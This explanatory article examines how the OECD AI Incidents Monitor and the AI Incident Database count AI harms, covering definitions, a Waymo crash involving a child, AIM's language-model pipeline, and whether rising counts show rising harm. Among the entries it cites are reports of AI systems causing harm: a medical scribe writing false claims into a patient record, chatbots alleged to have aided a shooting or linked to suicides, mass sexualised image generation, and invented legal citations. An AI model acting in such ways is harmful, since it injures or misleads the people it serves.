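# AI incident statistics in high-risk industries and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor: what incident counts can and cannot show

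## AI incidents, hazards and where the records come from

AI incident databases are public collections of records about events in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems caused harm or nearly did. Researchers, journalists and governments use them to learn how such systems fail and, increasingly, to argue about whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Two of the best known collect their records differently. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 member countries, gathers news articles automatically and sorts them with language models. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on members of the public to submit reports and human editors to check them. Both counts are rising, but they are counts of entries, and a single harmful event can produce one entry, several or none.

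### One crash in three kinds of file

On 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi run by Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, the same day, and five days later it filed the crash report required by a standing federal order. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page form that opened the agency's investigation, lists one crash, one injury and no deaths. It also describes the child's path, from behind a double-parked SUV towards the school, and gives an estimate of 3,067 vehicles covered by the investigation.

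The edited database, the AI Incident Database, lists the crash as a single entry, *Incident 1361*, with two news reports, a named editor and a title in which the car "reportedly" struck the child. Both reports are about the federal investigation, and the editor's summary takes the injury from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, so the second record largely repeats the first. Without the federal order, the crash might still have made the local news, since it happened outside a school and police attended, but a comparable mishap in a sector with no such rule could easily have gone unrecorded.

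The crash is harder to find in AIM. One entry from that March, the OECD's *Tesla and Waymo Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes and Disruptions* (2026), has a summary about crashes in Austin and a disrupted construction site in Nashville. It mentions a collision with a child only in the machine-written explanation of its label. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunctions Cause Traffic Disruptions and Emergency Response Interventions* (2026), dated five days later, has a summary about stuck cars and blocked intersections, and it too mentions a struck child in the explanation. Neither entry gives the location of the collision. It was probably Santa Monica, but KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reports that federal records show an earlier contact between a Waymo and a child. The earlier entry's harm labels include "Physical (injury)",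 while the later entry's only harm label is "Public interest", so a researcher who filtered AIM for physical injuries would find only the earlier one.

The sources also disagree about whether the child was hurt. A police spokesman called the crash a "non-injury collision" in Fox 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*. Waymo reported minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has its own investigation of the crash, writes that the student reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. The disagreement matters because the OECD's definition of an incident depends on whether harm occurred.

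### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out that definition in May 2024, after the OECD had compared more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of four kinds of harm:

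- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries takes in the financial and electoral systems;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights (damage to a person's reputation, hate speech and disinformation come under this heading);
- harm to property, communities or the environment, including financial loss.

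AI incidents include deliberate misuse and harm that occurs before deployment, such as when a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. An AI hazard is an event in which an AI system could plausibly have led to harm but is not known to have done so. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards. They also distinguish "serious" incidents, such as those that kill someone, but leave each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious.

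*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. "Alleged" means that the AIID's editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true. Because the definition includes near harm, it covers some events that the OECD would classify as hazards. The AIID records a vulnerability or concern with no associated event separately, as an "issue".

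Near harm is narrower than a near miss because Atherton and McGregor require that something outside the system prevented the harm. It includes a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Deployment Raises Safety Concerns After Near-Miss in San Francisco* (2026) describes a Waymo that narrowly avoided a toddler in a crosswalk. This is a hazard by Perset and Aranda's definition. Under the AIID's rules, it would be an incident if a parent had pulled the child back, but probably not if the car had braked as designed.

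Both databases hold claims, although only the AIID's definition uses the word "alleged". AIM applies the OECD definition to news articles, which the OECD says in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* it does not independently verify. The databases differ more in how they treat near misses, and that question remains unsettled. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025 and itself counted near misses as incidents. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) promised in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* to harmonise the AIID's "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", but two years later the AIID's guide still uses "issue".

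### High-risk industries

A high-risk industry is one where a failure can kill or injure people or cut off essential services. Transport, health care, finance and energy are the usual examples.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies the term "high-risk" to individual AI systems, largely according to their intended use, rather than to industries. Software that screens job applicants can therefore be high-risk even in a shoe shop, and a hospital can use AI tools that are not classed as high-risk. The Act's duty to report serious incidents also depends on the system rather than the sector, so reports under it will not add up to a record of any one industry.

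A language model assigns AIM's industry labels from news articles, and the labels describe what an event was about, not how badly things could have gone. Both of the March robotaxi entries have the label "Mobility and autonomous vehicles". Anyone using AIM to count incidents in high-risk industries has to choose which labels qualify and how to treat mild harms in dangerous sectors. For example, the AI Incident Database added an entry in September 2026 about an AI scribe, software that writes up medical consultations, that put a false claim of drug use into an Australian patient's record. Healthcare is a high-risk industry, but the harm in this case was distress and a wrong record. The same error in a note about allergies could have been far worse.

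### Three kinds of record

Automated news monitoring is the newest method. AIM entered its first phase in 2023. The OECD explains on its overview page, *AI Incidents*, that it started with the press because many incidents are never disclosed publicly. A commercial news service supplies the articles from a stream of more than 150,000 a day, and language models identify the incidents and hazards. This is faster and covers more than any team of editors could. The drawback is that a model, working from summaries, determines whether two clusters of articles concern the same event.

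The AIID is the main example of an edited collection. It opened to the public in late 2020 with somewhat fewer than 100 incidents. Its founders borrowed from aviation and from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme, in which security specialists give each known software flaw a single agreed number. By December 2022 the AIID held slightly more than 400 incidents and had a backlog of submissions about risks that had not yet harmed anyone. To handle these submissions, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the category of "issues". It also introduced "variants", which are new events that involve the same system as a known incident and have similar causes and harms. By default, the editors group variants under the first entry. This is sensible, but it means that a chatbot that fails a thousand people in the same way may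 add only one incident to the total.

The AIID's intake depends heavily on the reading habits and spare time of a small group. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report 5,866 submissions by about the middle of 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most of these contributors come across an article and forward it, while some also run keyword alerts or search in other languages.

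An editor then checks whether the source describes a specific event and identifies an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or near harm, and whether the evidence is adequate. To judge the system's role, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The editor then searches for an existing entry. If the event already has one, a second article, a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry is added to it as a further report.

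These rules work well for a car crash and less well for slow or repeated harm. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families. The AIID has a single entry for it, though a separate entry for each family could also be justified. Incidents can also be added long after they happen. In September 2026, the AIID's newest incidents included a Kansas police lieutenant's use of a licence-plate reader to monitor his estranged wife, which a local television station had covered in October 2022. A chart of entries by date added would show that harm almost four years too late.

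Some records come from reports that regulators require companies to file. The law sets the threshold for reporting, so a record exists whether or not a journalist covers the incident. Within its scope, such a record should be much more complete than one built from news, but that scope is limited. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes of vehicles with automated driving or certain driver-assistance systems. No comparable order covers most of the harms in the AIID and AIM, which range from deepfake fraud to bad advice from chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues describe the AI-specific reporting laws that do exist as narrow and fragmented.

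At the time of the count, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The two probably draw on much the same news. Because the AIID's total includes near harms, the like-for-like ratio of AIM to AIID entries is between six and ten to one. Both databases cover the same world, so a gap this large must come mostly from differences in how they record events.

### The arithmetic of an incident count

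Mengesha and colleagues argue that a raw count mixes at least three things: how much people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how readily the harm gets reported. The robotaxi entries suggest two more. One event can turn up in several entries, and some entries have no distinct event behind them. Put together, these give a simple formula:

**entries = exposure × harm rate × recording probability × entries per recorded event + false entries**

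Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as miles driven, patients scanned or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure, so multiplying the two gives the total number of harmful events. (If a database includes near harms, the rate has to include them too.) Recording probability is the chance that such an event enters a given database. Entries per recorded event is an average, which duplicates can push above one and which falls when one entry covers several crashes. False entries include stories that a classifier or editor mistook for incidents, and composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern or trend entered as if they described a single event.

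The total number of harmful events can rise even when the risk per trip stays the same. For example, if robotaxis in a country made 10 million trips one year and 20 million the next, and caused two harmful events per million trips in both years, the total would rise from 20 to 40.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (million trips) | 10 | 20 |
| Harm rate (events per million trips) | 2 | 2 |
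| Harmful events | 20 | 40 |
| Recording probability | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Recorded events | 10 | 24 |
| Entries per recorded event | 1.5 | 2 |
| Entries from real events | 15 | 48 |
| False entries | 5 | 12 |
| **Total entries** | **20** | **60** |

Entries triple, even though a trip is exactly as dangerous in the second year as in the first. Harmful events double, a real increase that matters a good deal to hospitals and insurers. The rest of the rise comes from heavier press coverage and from more duplicates and mistakes. If the harm rate in the second year were halved and everything else in that column stayed the same, the number of harmful events would stay at 20, but the count of entries would still rise from 20 to 36.

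"AI is causing more harm" and "AI is becoming more dangerous" are separate claims. The first is about exposure multiplied by the harm rate, and the second is about the harm rate alone. Neither follows from the incident total, because one number cannot determine five unknowns. Aviation, the model for the AI Incident Database (AIID), does have exposure data. The AIID's page on incident criteria cites an 81-fold fall in air deaths since 1970, a figure that accounts for passenger miles. For most AI systems, nobody publishes an equivalent measure. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

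## How the OECD monitor turns news into a count

Three terms in that formula depend on how AIM works: the recording probability, the number of entries per recorded event and the number of false entries. AIM is almost entirely automated, and the OECD describes the steps on its methodology page. As an example, suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist on a Monday evening, and by Wednesday a local television station, a national newspaper and a technology site have covered the crash.

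### From news articles to an entry

The articles reach AIM through Event Registry, a commercial news service. Event Registry groups articles about the same occurrence into a cluster, which it calls an "event", and tags the cluster with the concepts it contains. AIM takes only clusters with AI-related tags, and the OECD's examples are artificial intelligence, machine learning, generative AI, self-driving car and facial recognition. The taxi crash is easily included because "self-driving car" is itself a tag. A story about a hospital whose "scheduling software" lost urgent referrals may be left out if no journalist calls the software AI. The full list of tags may be longer, but none of the examples is specific to medicine, banking or power grids, so this first step probably favours transport incidents.

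Language models then sort the clusters into AI incidents, AI hazards and unrelated events, using Event Registry's summary of each one. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, removes the clusters that look unrelated, and a larger one, GPT-4o, classifies the rest. A later step can still remove a cluster that the small model wrongly keeps, but the published method has no step for recovering one it wrongly discards.

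Because few news clusters describe real incidents or hazards, a classifier that rarely accepts irrelevant news can still produce a poor database. The OECD puts the intake at about 1,000 AI-related clusters a day, of which a few dozen at most become entries. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 describe real incidents or hazards and a classifier finds nine of them. If it also wrongly accepts 1% of the other 990, it adds about ten false entries, and more than half of the day's entries are wrong.

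AIM has a second check that should reduce this problem. The models classify each article separately, this time from its text, and the cluster takes the most common label among its articles. In the OECD's example, a cluster first labeled an incident has three articles. The models classify two of them as hazards, so AIM relabels the cluster as a hazard. If the models classify none of the articles as an incident or a hazard, AIM drops the cluster.

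The label for the taxi crash could depend on which outlets covered it. If two articles repeated a police statement that the cyclist was unhurt and a third quoted her sister saying she had broken her wrist, the majority vote would probably label the crash a hazard. Sources on the Santa Monica collision disagreed similarly. Taking a majority is a sensible way to reduce the effect of a model's random errors, but it does not help when the best-informed reporter is in the minority. The published method also has no rule for ties, which could easily arise when a cluster has only two articles.

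Once the cluster has a label, a third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the metadata, including the type of harm, its severity, the country, the industry and the groups affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which AIM selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country. This keeps obscure websites from supplying the facts, but it may also exclude local papers close to the scene. Researchers recode such details themselves in *Whose Risks Count?* and similar work. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for ranking AI harms by severity, uses a different database, partly because AIM relies on automated extraction to identify the people affected.

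The model generates the summary and metadata once, when AIM adds the entry. If the cyclist died of her injuries the following week, the entry could still list an injury. This is a particular weakness for high-risk industries, where the full extent of a harm may take weeks to emerge.

The last step is a check for duplicates. AIM converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compares it with the embeddings of existing entries using cosine similarity:

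**similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)**

Here *a* and *b* are two embeddings, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. The closer the score is to 1, the more similar the two summaries are. AIM selects the ten existing entries with the highest scores, and o3-mini assesses whether the new event belongs with any of them. If none fits, AIM creates a new entry.

Two summaries can be very similar without describing the same event. A taxi company might have two crashes in the same city in the same month, and their summaries could be almost identical. The summary of a crash could also look quite different from the summary of the lawsuit that follows it. The limit of ten candidates may also cause missed matches in subjects with many similar incidents, such as robotaxi collisions or deepfake scams, because o3-mini can't choose the right entry if ten others score higher.

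### Why later coverage can become a new entry

AIM's software runs every day on events that are one to four days old. For four days, it adds new articles to an event's entry. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of media coverage while giving Event Registry time to group the articles. It acknowledges that an article published later is "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

In the cyclist's case, the window closes at the end of the week. Suppose that a regulator opens an investigation two weeks later, the cyclist sues in the spring and the company settles the following year. Each step brings new articles, which Event Registry will probably put in a new cluster because they report a new development. The articles still describe an injury involving an AI system, so the models are likely to classify each cluster as an incident, and only the duplicate check then prevents one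 collision from becoming four entries.

Mengesha and colleagues think the window probably has a real effect on AIM's totals, because articles about an incident often appear months or even years after it. The AI Incident Database adds such articles to the original entry. In *Whose Risks Count?*, which compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) likewise counted later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. Before using AIM's reports, they had to screen each one again for actual harm and the involvement of an AI system, then merge duplicates.

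The window probably adds the most entries per event in industries that already receive the most scrutiny. A serious road crash can bring in investigators, insurers and lawyers, and each may set off a new round of coverage, while a dosing error in a hospital may produce one article or none.

Relying on news reports also makes dates harder to interpret. Allmendinger and colleagues assembled 9,001 incidents from AIM and two edited databases, but only 4,276 of the records gave a starting date for the harm. They used the database date for the rest. An old crash that returns to the news because of a court case can therefore look like a new one.

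### The method before November 2024

The trial version of AIM that the OECD released in 2023 used quite different software. The OECD's *Event Registry data*, an archived note on the earlier method, describes a system that analyzed one sentence at a time. The system first picked out the names of companies, products, people and other entities. Then, for each pair of names, a neural network built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, estimated the probability that the sentence described an AI incident involving that pair.

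The note's example is a sentence about a Tesla that failed to stop at a junction with its Autopilot system on, hit a parked car and killed a 22-year-old woman. Its pairs include "Tesla" and "Autopilot", "Tesla" and "Model S", and "Autopilot" and the victim's name, any of which could represent the incident. The approach suits a crash with a known manufacturer and a named victim. It probably worked less well for a sentence about "an algorithm" that had cut the benefits of "hundreds of families", which contains no names.

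Event Registry trained the network on 766 examples of incidents and 996 examples of other news that it chose because they resembled incidents. The test used a separate set of 245 incidents and 94 non-incidents. Of the sentences the network flagged, 89% described incidents (precision), and it flagged 90% of the incidents in the set (recall).

Precision on live news could have been well below 89%, because incidents are a tiny fraction of the daily news but made up nearly three quarters of the test examples. A recall of 90% means that the network found about 220 of the 245 incidents in the test, and a precision of 89% then implies about 27 false alarms, or almost three in ten of the 94 non-incidents. The non-incidents were deliberately difficult, so the false-alarm rate on ordinary news was presumably much lower, but even a much lower rate could produce many false alarms relative to the small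 number of real incidents.

A second network assigned the labels, using the sentence that mentioned the incident and the two after it. The OECD reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 76% for severity, 67% for the groups harmed and 57% for the type of harm. The note has no score for industry, although the network assigned that label too. The methodology page for the current system has no accuracy figures, so there is no official estimate for either system of how often an entry with a health-care label is about health care.

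The earlier definition of AI was also very broad. It covered any system that did a job people once thought required human intelligence, and the OECD's example is a simple credit-scoring system based purely on statistics. Lenders have used such systems for decades, so some of AIM's older finance entries may concern software that few people would now call AI. The definition of an incident was looser too, since it included "deviations from expected performance", whether or not they could plausibly have led to harm.

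In November 2024 the OECD switched to the language models and began reclassifying AIM's older entries with them. It is unclear whether this work is finished. On 2 December 2026 the OECD's methodology page still described it as under way, in the same words the OECD had used in September 2025. The page also still listed GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, which OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025. Either the reclassification has taken more than two years or the page is out of date, in which case the OECD may no longer use those models.

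Even if the relabelling is complete, the older and newer entries may not be comparable. The OECD says the relabelling covers incidents and hazards that AIM had already collected. Taken literally, this means the language models can correct or remove an old entry but cannot recover an event that the earlier network missed. November 2024 is best treated as a break in the series, because some of the difference between totals from before and after that month will come from the change of method, and nobody outside the OECD can tell how much.

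### Ten entries a day or thirty?

The OECD gives two figures for AIM's daily output on the same page: around 10 incidents and hazards in a summary table, and an average of 30 in a note just below it. Neither figure has a date, but both were already on the page in September 2025.

*Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026), a text analysis from Fordham University, used 3,494 records copied from the AIM website in October 2024, just before AIM changed its method. Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 incidents and hazards sometime between April and June 2026. If all the additional entries came after the change, AIM added an average of roughly 18 to 21 a day.

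An average of 30 a day over that period would have produced more entries than AIM held in total. An average of 10 would have produced about 5,300 to 6,100. That would leave at least 8,400 older entries, more than twice as many as the Fordham study found. The test is inconclusive because the relabelling may have changed the older total and the copy from October 2024 may have been incomplete. The rate may have been near 10 when the new method started and since risen to 30 or more. For the period as a whole, about 20 a day is a better estimate than either official figure.

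The size of the intake is uncertain too. At the 2023 launch, the OECD said the platform scanned 150,000 news sources and collected more than a million stories a day. The current methodology page gives the figure as 150,000 articles a day, and the archived note gives it as 150,000 articles in English. If the last description is right, harm reported only in Portuguese or Hindi has little chance of entering AIM. The language filter on AIM's website offers Arabic, English, French and German.

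### Counting the incidents in one industry

To count the incidents in an industry, a user chooses a label from the industry filter on the OECD's AIM website and notes the number of entries that remain. In September 2026, the filter had 23 labels: the 21 from the earlier system, plus "General or personal use" and "Other".

| Industry | Closest AIM label | Labels that might hold related entries |
|---|---|---|
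| Transport | Mobility and autonomous vehicles | Logistics, wholesale, and retail; Travel, leisure, and hospitality |
| Health care | Healthcare, drugs, and biotechnology | General or personal use |
| Finance | Financial and insurance services | Digital security; Consumer services |
| Energy | Energy, raw materials, and utilities | Environmental services; IT infrastructure and hosting |

The right-hand column is an inference from the names of the labels. An incident in which a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice at home could reasonably fall under health care or personal use, and one in which a scammer imitates a bank manager's voice could fall under finance or digital security. The labels are also broad. The energy label covers mines and water companies as well as power grids, and neither aviation nor rail has its own label.

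An industry count therefore depends on the single label that o3-mini gives each entry. A wrong label removes the entry from the correct industry's total and may add it to another's. Some of these errors will cancel out, but consistent ones, such as labeling every scam as digital security, would not.

There appears to be no published breakdown of AIM's entries for transport, health care, finance and energy. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes, including health, privacy, cyberattacks, child safety and synthetic media. A theme can include entries from several industries, so the health theme cannot be used as a count of incidents in hospitals and clinics. Users can get a figure for each industry from the website's filter, but the figure needs a date because AIM adds entries every day and may still be relabelling old ones.

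Checking such a figure takes some effort because AIM has no bulk download. Mengesha and colleagues could export at most 100 results at a time. They narrowed their search with AIM's filters for country, type of system and type of harm, changed the date range for each export and joined the files. At 20 entries a day, an unfiltered export covers about five days. Downloading all 14,530 entries they counted would have taken at least 146 exports.

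Filtering by industry makes the task manageable, but it relies on the label that a careful researcher would want to check. A researcher who reads only the entries labeled health care can find those that do not belong there, but would have to go through the rest of the database to find health-care incidents that the model assigned to other industries.

An entry may link to many articles, which also makes the text behind the entries laborious to analyze. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examined how companies and others respond to AI failures, using 9,705 entries from AIM and two other databases, with a single article representing each entry. That is reasonable at such a scale, but an article from the first days of coverage will often leave out what investigators and courts establish later.

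### From "evidence base" to "media discourse monitor"

In its 2023 post launching AIM, the OECD described AI incidents as "increasing rapidly worldwide" and called those in the media "only the tip of the iceberg". It intended AIM to give policymakers evidence in real time and to inform a common system for reporting incidents. The trial version had a "future threats" checkbox that showed only news about what might happen. This seems to have been a forerunner of the hazard category. On its overview page, the OECD describes AIM as a "reality check" on its definitions and "not the final product".

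By September 2026 the OECD was describing the tool more modestly, as an "Automated media discourse monitor of AI incidents and hazards (Beta)". This is more accurate, since AIM measures what the press reports about harm from AI. According to the same page, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even as they seem to attract more attention. However, the OECD still titles the page "an evidence base for trustworthy AI" and presents AIM as a source of insight for policymakers.

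The OECD asks people not to report the information in AIM as the official view of the organisation or its member countries. On the methodology page, it also says that it cannot guarantee the accuracy or completeness of the articles and that including an incident does not mean endorsing it. A headline that begins "OECD finds" would therefore give an AIM total more authority than the OECD claims for it.

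The OECD plans to add other sources. It is developing a process for open submissions, which will follow the 29 criteria for describing an incident in the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). It also intends to add court rulings and the decisions of supervisory authorities where they exist. These were still plans on 2 December 2026, and the OECD's description of them had not changed since September 2025.

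Court rulings would add facts that a judge had tested, which is a clear improvement on early press reports. But a ruling may come years after the harm, so AIM would need a reliable way to link it to the original entry, and a four-day window is too short for that. Open submissions would make harmful events more likely to be recorded, so the count would probably jump when the new channel opened, even if the number of those events stayed the same.

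## The case that rising counts show rising harm

Counts in both databases have grown quickly, and many people who work with them take this as evidence that AI is doing more harm. The OECD's overview page states that "the data that does exist shows an exponential increase in AI incidents". *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a report by the AI policy organisation The Future Society on a meeting of 36 experts, describes malicious uses of AI as "increasing exponentially". Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) quotes Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, as saying that "AI is already causing real world harm." Atherton's own *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) calls deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model" and harm "increasingly systematized".

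The argument behind these statements is that two databases with very different methods both show steep growth, so the growth is unlikely to be a product of either method. Both databases miss most harm, so on this view the real total must be higher. AI use is also spreading, which would add to the total even if each use were as safe as before. Some entries are hard to dispute because a court or regulator has established what happened.

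### How fast the counts are growing

Figures for the AIID's growth usually come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025; the annual number had stayed below 100 until 2022. For AIM, the OECD working paper on media trends gives a monthly average of 92 in 2022 and 324 in 2025. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop*, an article in the trade publication Anti-Corruption Report, gives a similar figure for 2025, about 330 a month.

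| Measure | Earlier period | Later period | Growth factor | Main obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incidents per year | 233 (2024) | 362 (2025) | 1.55 | Editors keep adding to past years |
| AIID new entries per month | 34 (Aug–Oct 2025) | 60 (Aug to mid-Nov 2026) | 1.8 | Many entries concern older events |
| AIM monthly average | 92 (2022) | 324 (2025) | 3.5 | New method from November 2024 |
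| AIM net new entries per month | 324 (2025 average) | 660 (late May to early Dec 2026) | 2.0 | The OECD also revises and removes entries |

AIM's 3.5-fold rise over three years averages about 52% a year. Booth reports that the AIID's count rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and two years at 50% followed by one at 55% also multiply to about 3.5. This fits the word "exponential", which means growth by a similar proportion each year, and at this pace the counts double about every 20 months. But three years is a short period, and other curves would also fit.

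The AIID comparison of 2024 with 2025 is the most reliable in the table. Stanford HAI uses the AIID as its primary source because it considers the records more stable, but it warns that the totals for past years keep changing. If both figures come from the same download, incidents from 2024 had a year longer to be added, so the true growth is probably a little higher than 55%.

The AIM comparison of 2022 with 2025 is weaker because the method changed between those years. Stanford HAI's chart of AIM data also spans the change. It starts in 2020 and peaks at 435 incidents in January 2026, when the six-month average was 326. That average excludes hazards, whereas the OECD paper's figure of 324 includes them, so the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence.

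Only running totals are available for the rest of 2026. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards on 2 December, up from about 15,355 in late May, an average increase of about 660 a month. If about 63% of these were incidents, as in the count by Mengesha and colleagues, there were about 420 incidents a month, 1.3 times Stanford HAI's average. But hazards may now make up a larger share. Six of the nine entries dated 2 December were hazards, including Elon Musk's warning that AI could cause human extinction, which the monitor lists under "Physical (death)".

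AIM's total can also fall. The OECD's site showed about 17,629 entries when the newest was from 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The OECD may have merged duplicates or removed mistakes. The estimated growth rate therefore depends on the starting point. The November total of about 18,935 implies 23 new entries a day from the higher September figure and 34 from the lower.

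The AI Incident Database (AIID) has also been growing faster. Atherton's roundup for August to October 2025 covers 101 new incident numbers, and the next three quarterly batches had 108, 109 and 148. By mid-November 2026 the AIID had reached Incident 1828, adding another 210 in three and a half months. These figures count incidents by the date an editor added them, not the date they happened. At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated videos around an election there and searched back through local news. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Concentrated searches of Balkan news had also added entries in the previous quarter.

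A count of 2026 incidents by the date they happened will take longer. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average reporting delay of 170 days for the AIID's driverless-car incidents, so until well into 2027, counts will understate how many incidents happened in the second half of 2026.

### Two databases, one press

Stanford HAI notes that the databases track incidents differently and that both nevertheless "show a consistent and sharp increase". How much this agreement proves depends on what the databases have in common. Leaving aside duplicates and false entries, the number of incidents in either one is roughly:

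**harmful events × chance of press coverage × chance that the database picks up the story**

The AIID and AIM collect incidents separately. If the AIID's editors had worked harder, or AIM's new models had accepted more stories, one count should have grown faster than the other. Similar growth in both makes these explanations less likely, although unrelated changes in the two databases could have produced it by coincidence.

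Both databases share the other two factors. If entries rose 3.5-fold, harm may have risen 3.5-fold while the chance of coverage held steady, stayed flat while the chance of coverage rose 3.5-fold, or risen 1.75-fold while the chance of coverage doubled. Because both databases draw on the same newspapers, their agreement can't show which of these happened. In January 2026 an OECD team reported that incidents had held steady as a share of AI news, which is consistent with all three.

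Some of the other apparent support also comes from a single source, the AIID. The Future Society report cites Booth's article, which relies on the database. Abraham and colleagues recount that Atherton's line about a "default business model" led to a *Guardian* article four days later. Its headline attributed the finding to a "study", which was an informal blog post about the AIID's latest entries.

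A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey provides a better check because it does not rely on press coverage. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents. Stanford HAI emphasises that the affected organisations had more incidents each, with the share reporting three to five rising from 30% to 50% and the share reporting one or two falling from 42% to 29%. However, the share reporting ten or more also fell, from 11% to 8%. If each band is counted at its midpoint, and the top band at 12, the average per affected organisation barely changed, from about 4.3 incidents to 4.4.

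This is some evidence against a 55% rise in harm at the average company. It is weak evidence about total harm, since the number of companies using AI may have grown, and the survey excludes China. Business leaders are also unlikely to know about individuals who lose their savings to deepfake scams, and scams account for much of the growth in the AIID.

### A higher floor

Atherton told Booth that all the world's reporting covers "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI harms. A single entry can also cover harm on a large scale. Booth cites an estimate that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the start of 2026, and the AIID covers the main episode in one entry, Incident 1329. Incident 1824 covers a romance scam in Taiwan that prosecutors say defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least US$28 million. If AI lets each scam reach more victims,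 the number of entries could even understate the growth in harm.

An incident count without duplicates and mistakes is therefore a reasonable lower bound on the amount of harm, but harm may grow more slowly than the count. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur each year, and the databases record 10% of them in the first year and 35% in the second. The count rises from 100 to 350 even though the amount of harm stays the same.

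People who argue that rising counts show rising harm usually also claim that the databases miss nearly all harmful events, but that claim weakens their argument. The share of events recorded cannot exceed 100%, so the lower it was at the start, the more of the rise better recording could explain. If the databases had recorded half of all harmful events in 2022, better recording could at most have doubled the count, and the rest of a 3.5-fold rise would have to come from an increase in harmful events. If they had recorded one event in a hundred, better recording could explain the whole rise.

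An incident count that is only a minimum can still show growth in harm when the earlier level was close to zero. Nobody could misuse ChatGPT before its release in November 2022, so any harm involving it is an increase on the years before. At AIM's launch, the OECD wrote that it was "no surprise" to see generative AI incidents grow rapidly after that month. Booth reports that since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Reports of malicious use have risen eightfold since 2022. Convincing fake video became cheap and widely available during those years, so greater press attention is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

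This shows that some kinds of harm have grown since 2022, but not how quickly, or whether they grew between 2024 and 2025. It is also a poor guide to harm in hospitals, transport or power grids. Booth's breakdown comes from a tracker that uses a language model to classify AIID incidents. In that tracker, reports of discrimination and AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025. The tracker's page on MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* advises readers to treat such trends as indicative, partly because reporting to the AIID is voluntary.

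### What courts and regulators have confirmed

Some entries are supported by court or government action as well as press reports. In November 2026 AIM added the case of a British man convicted of using ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. The AIID has several cases in which US courts sanctioned lawyers for citing nonexistent rulings. It also has a December 2025 incident in which the Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after a vehicle struck two pedestrians.

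When people die, official sources usually confirm the deaths but not AI's role in them. People certainly died in the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, but in its title for Incident 1487, the AIID writes only that ChatGPT "was alleged" to have aided the planning. It uses similar wording in its entries on suicides after chatbot conversations and on a patient's stroke after surgery with an AI-enabled navigation system, although those harms are also certain.

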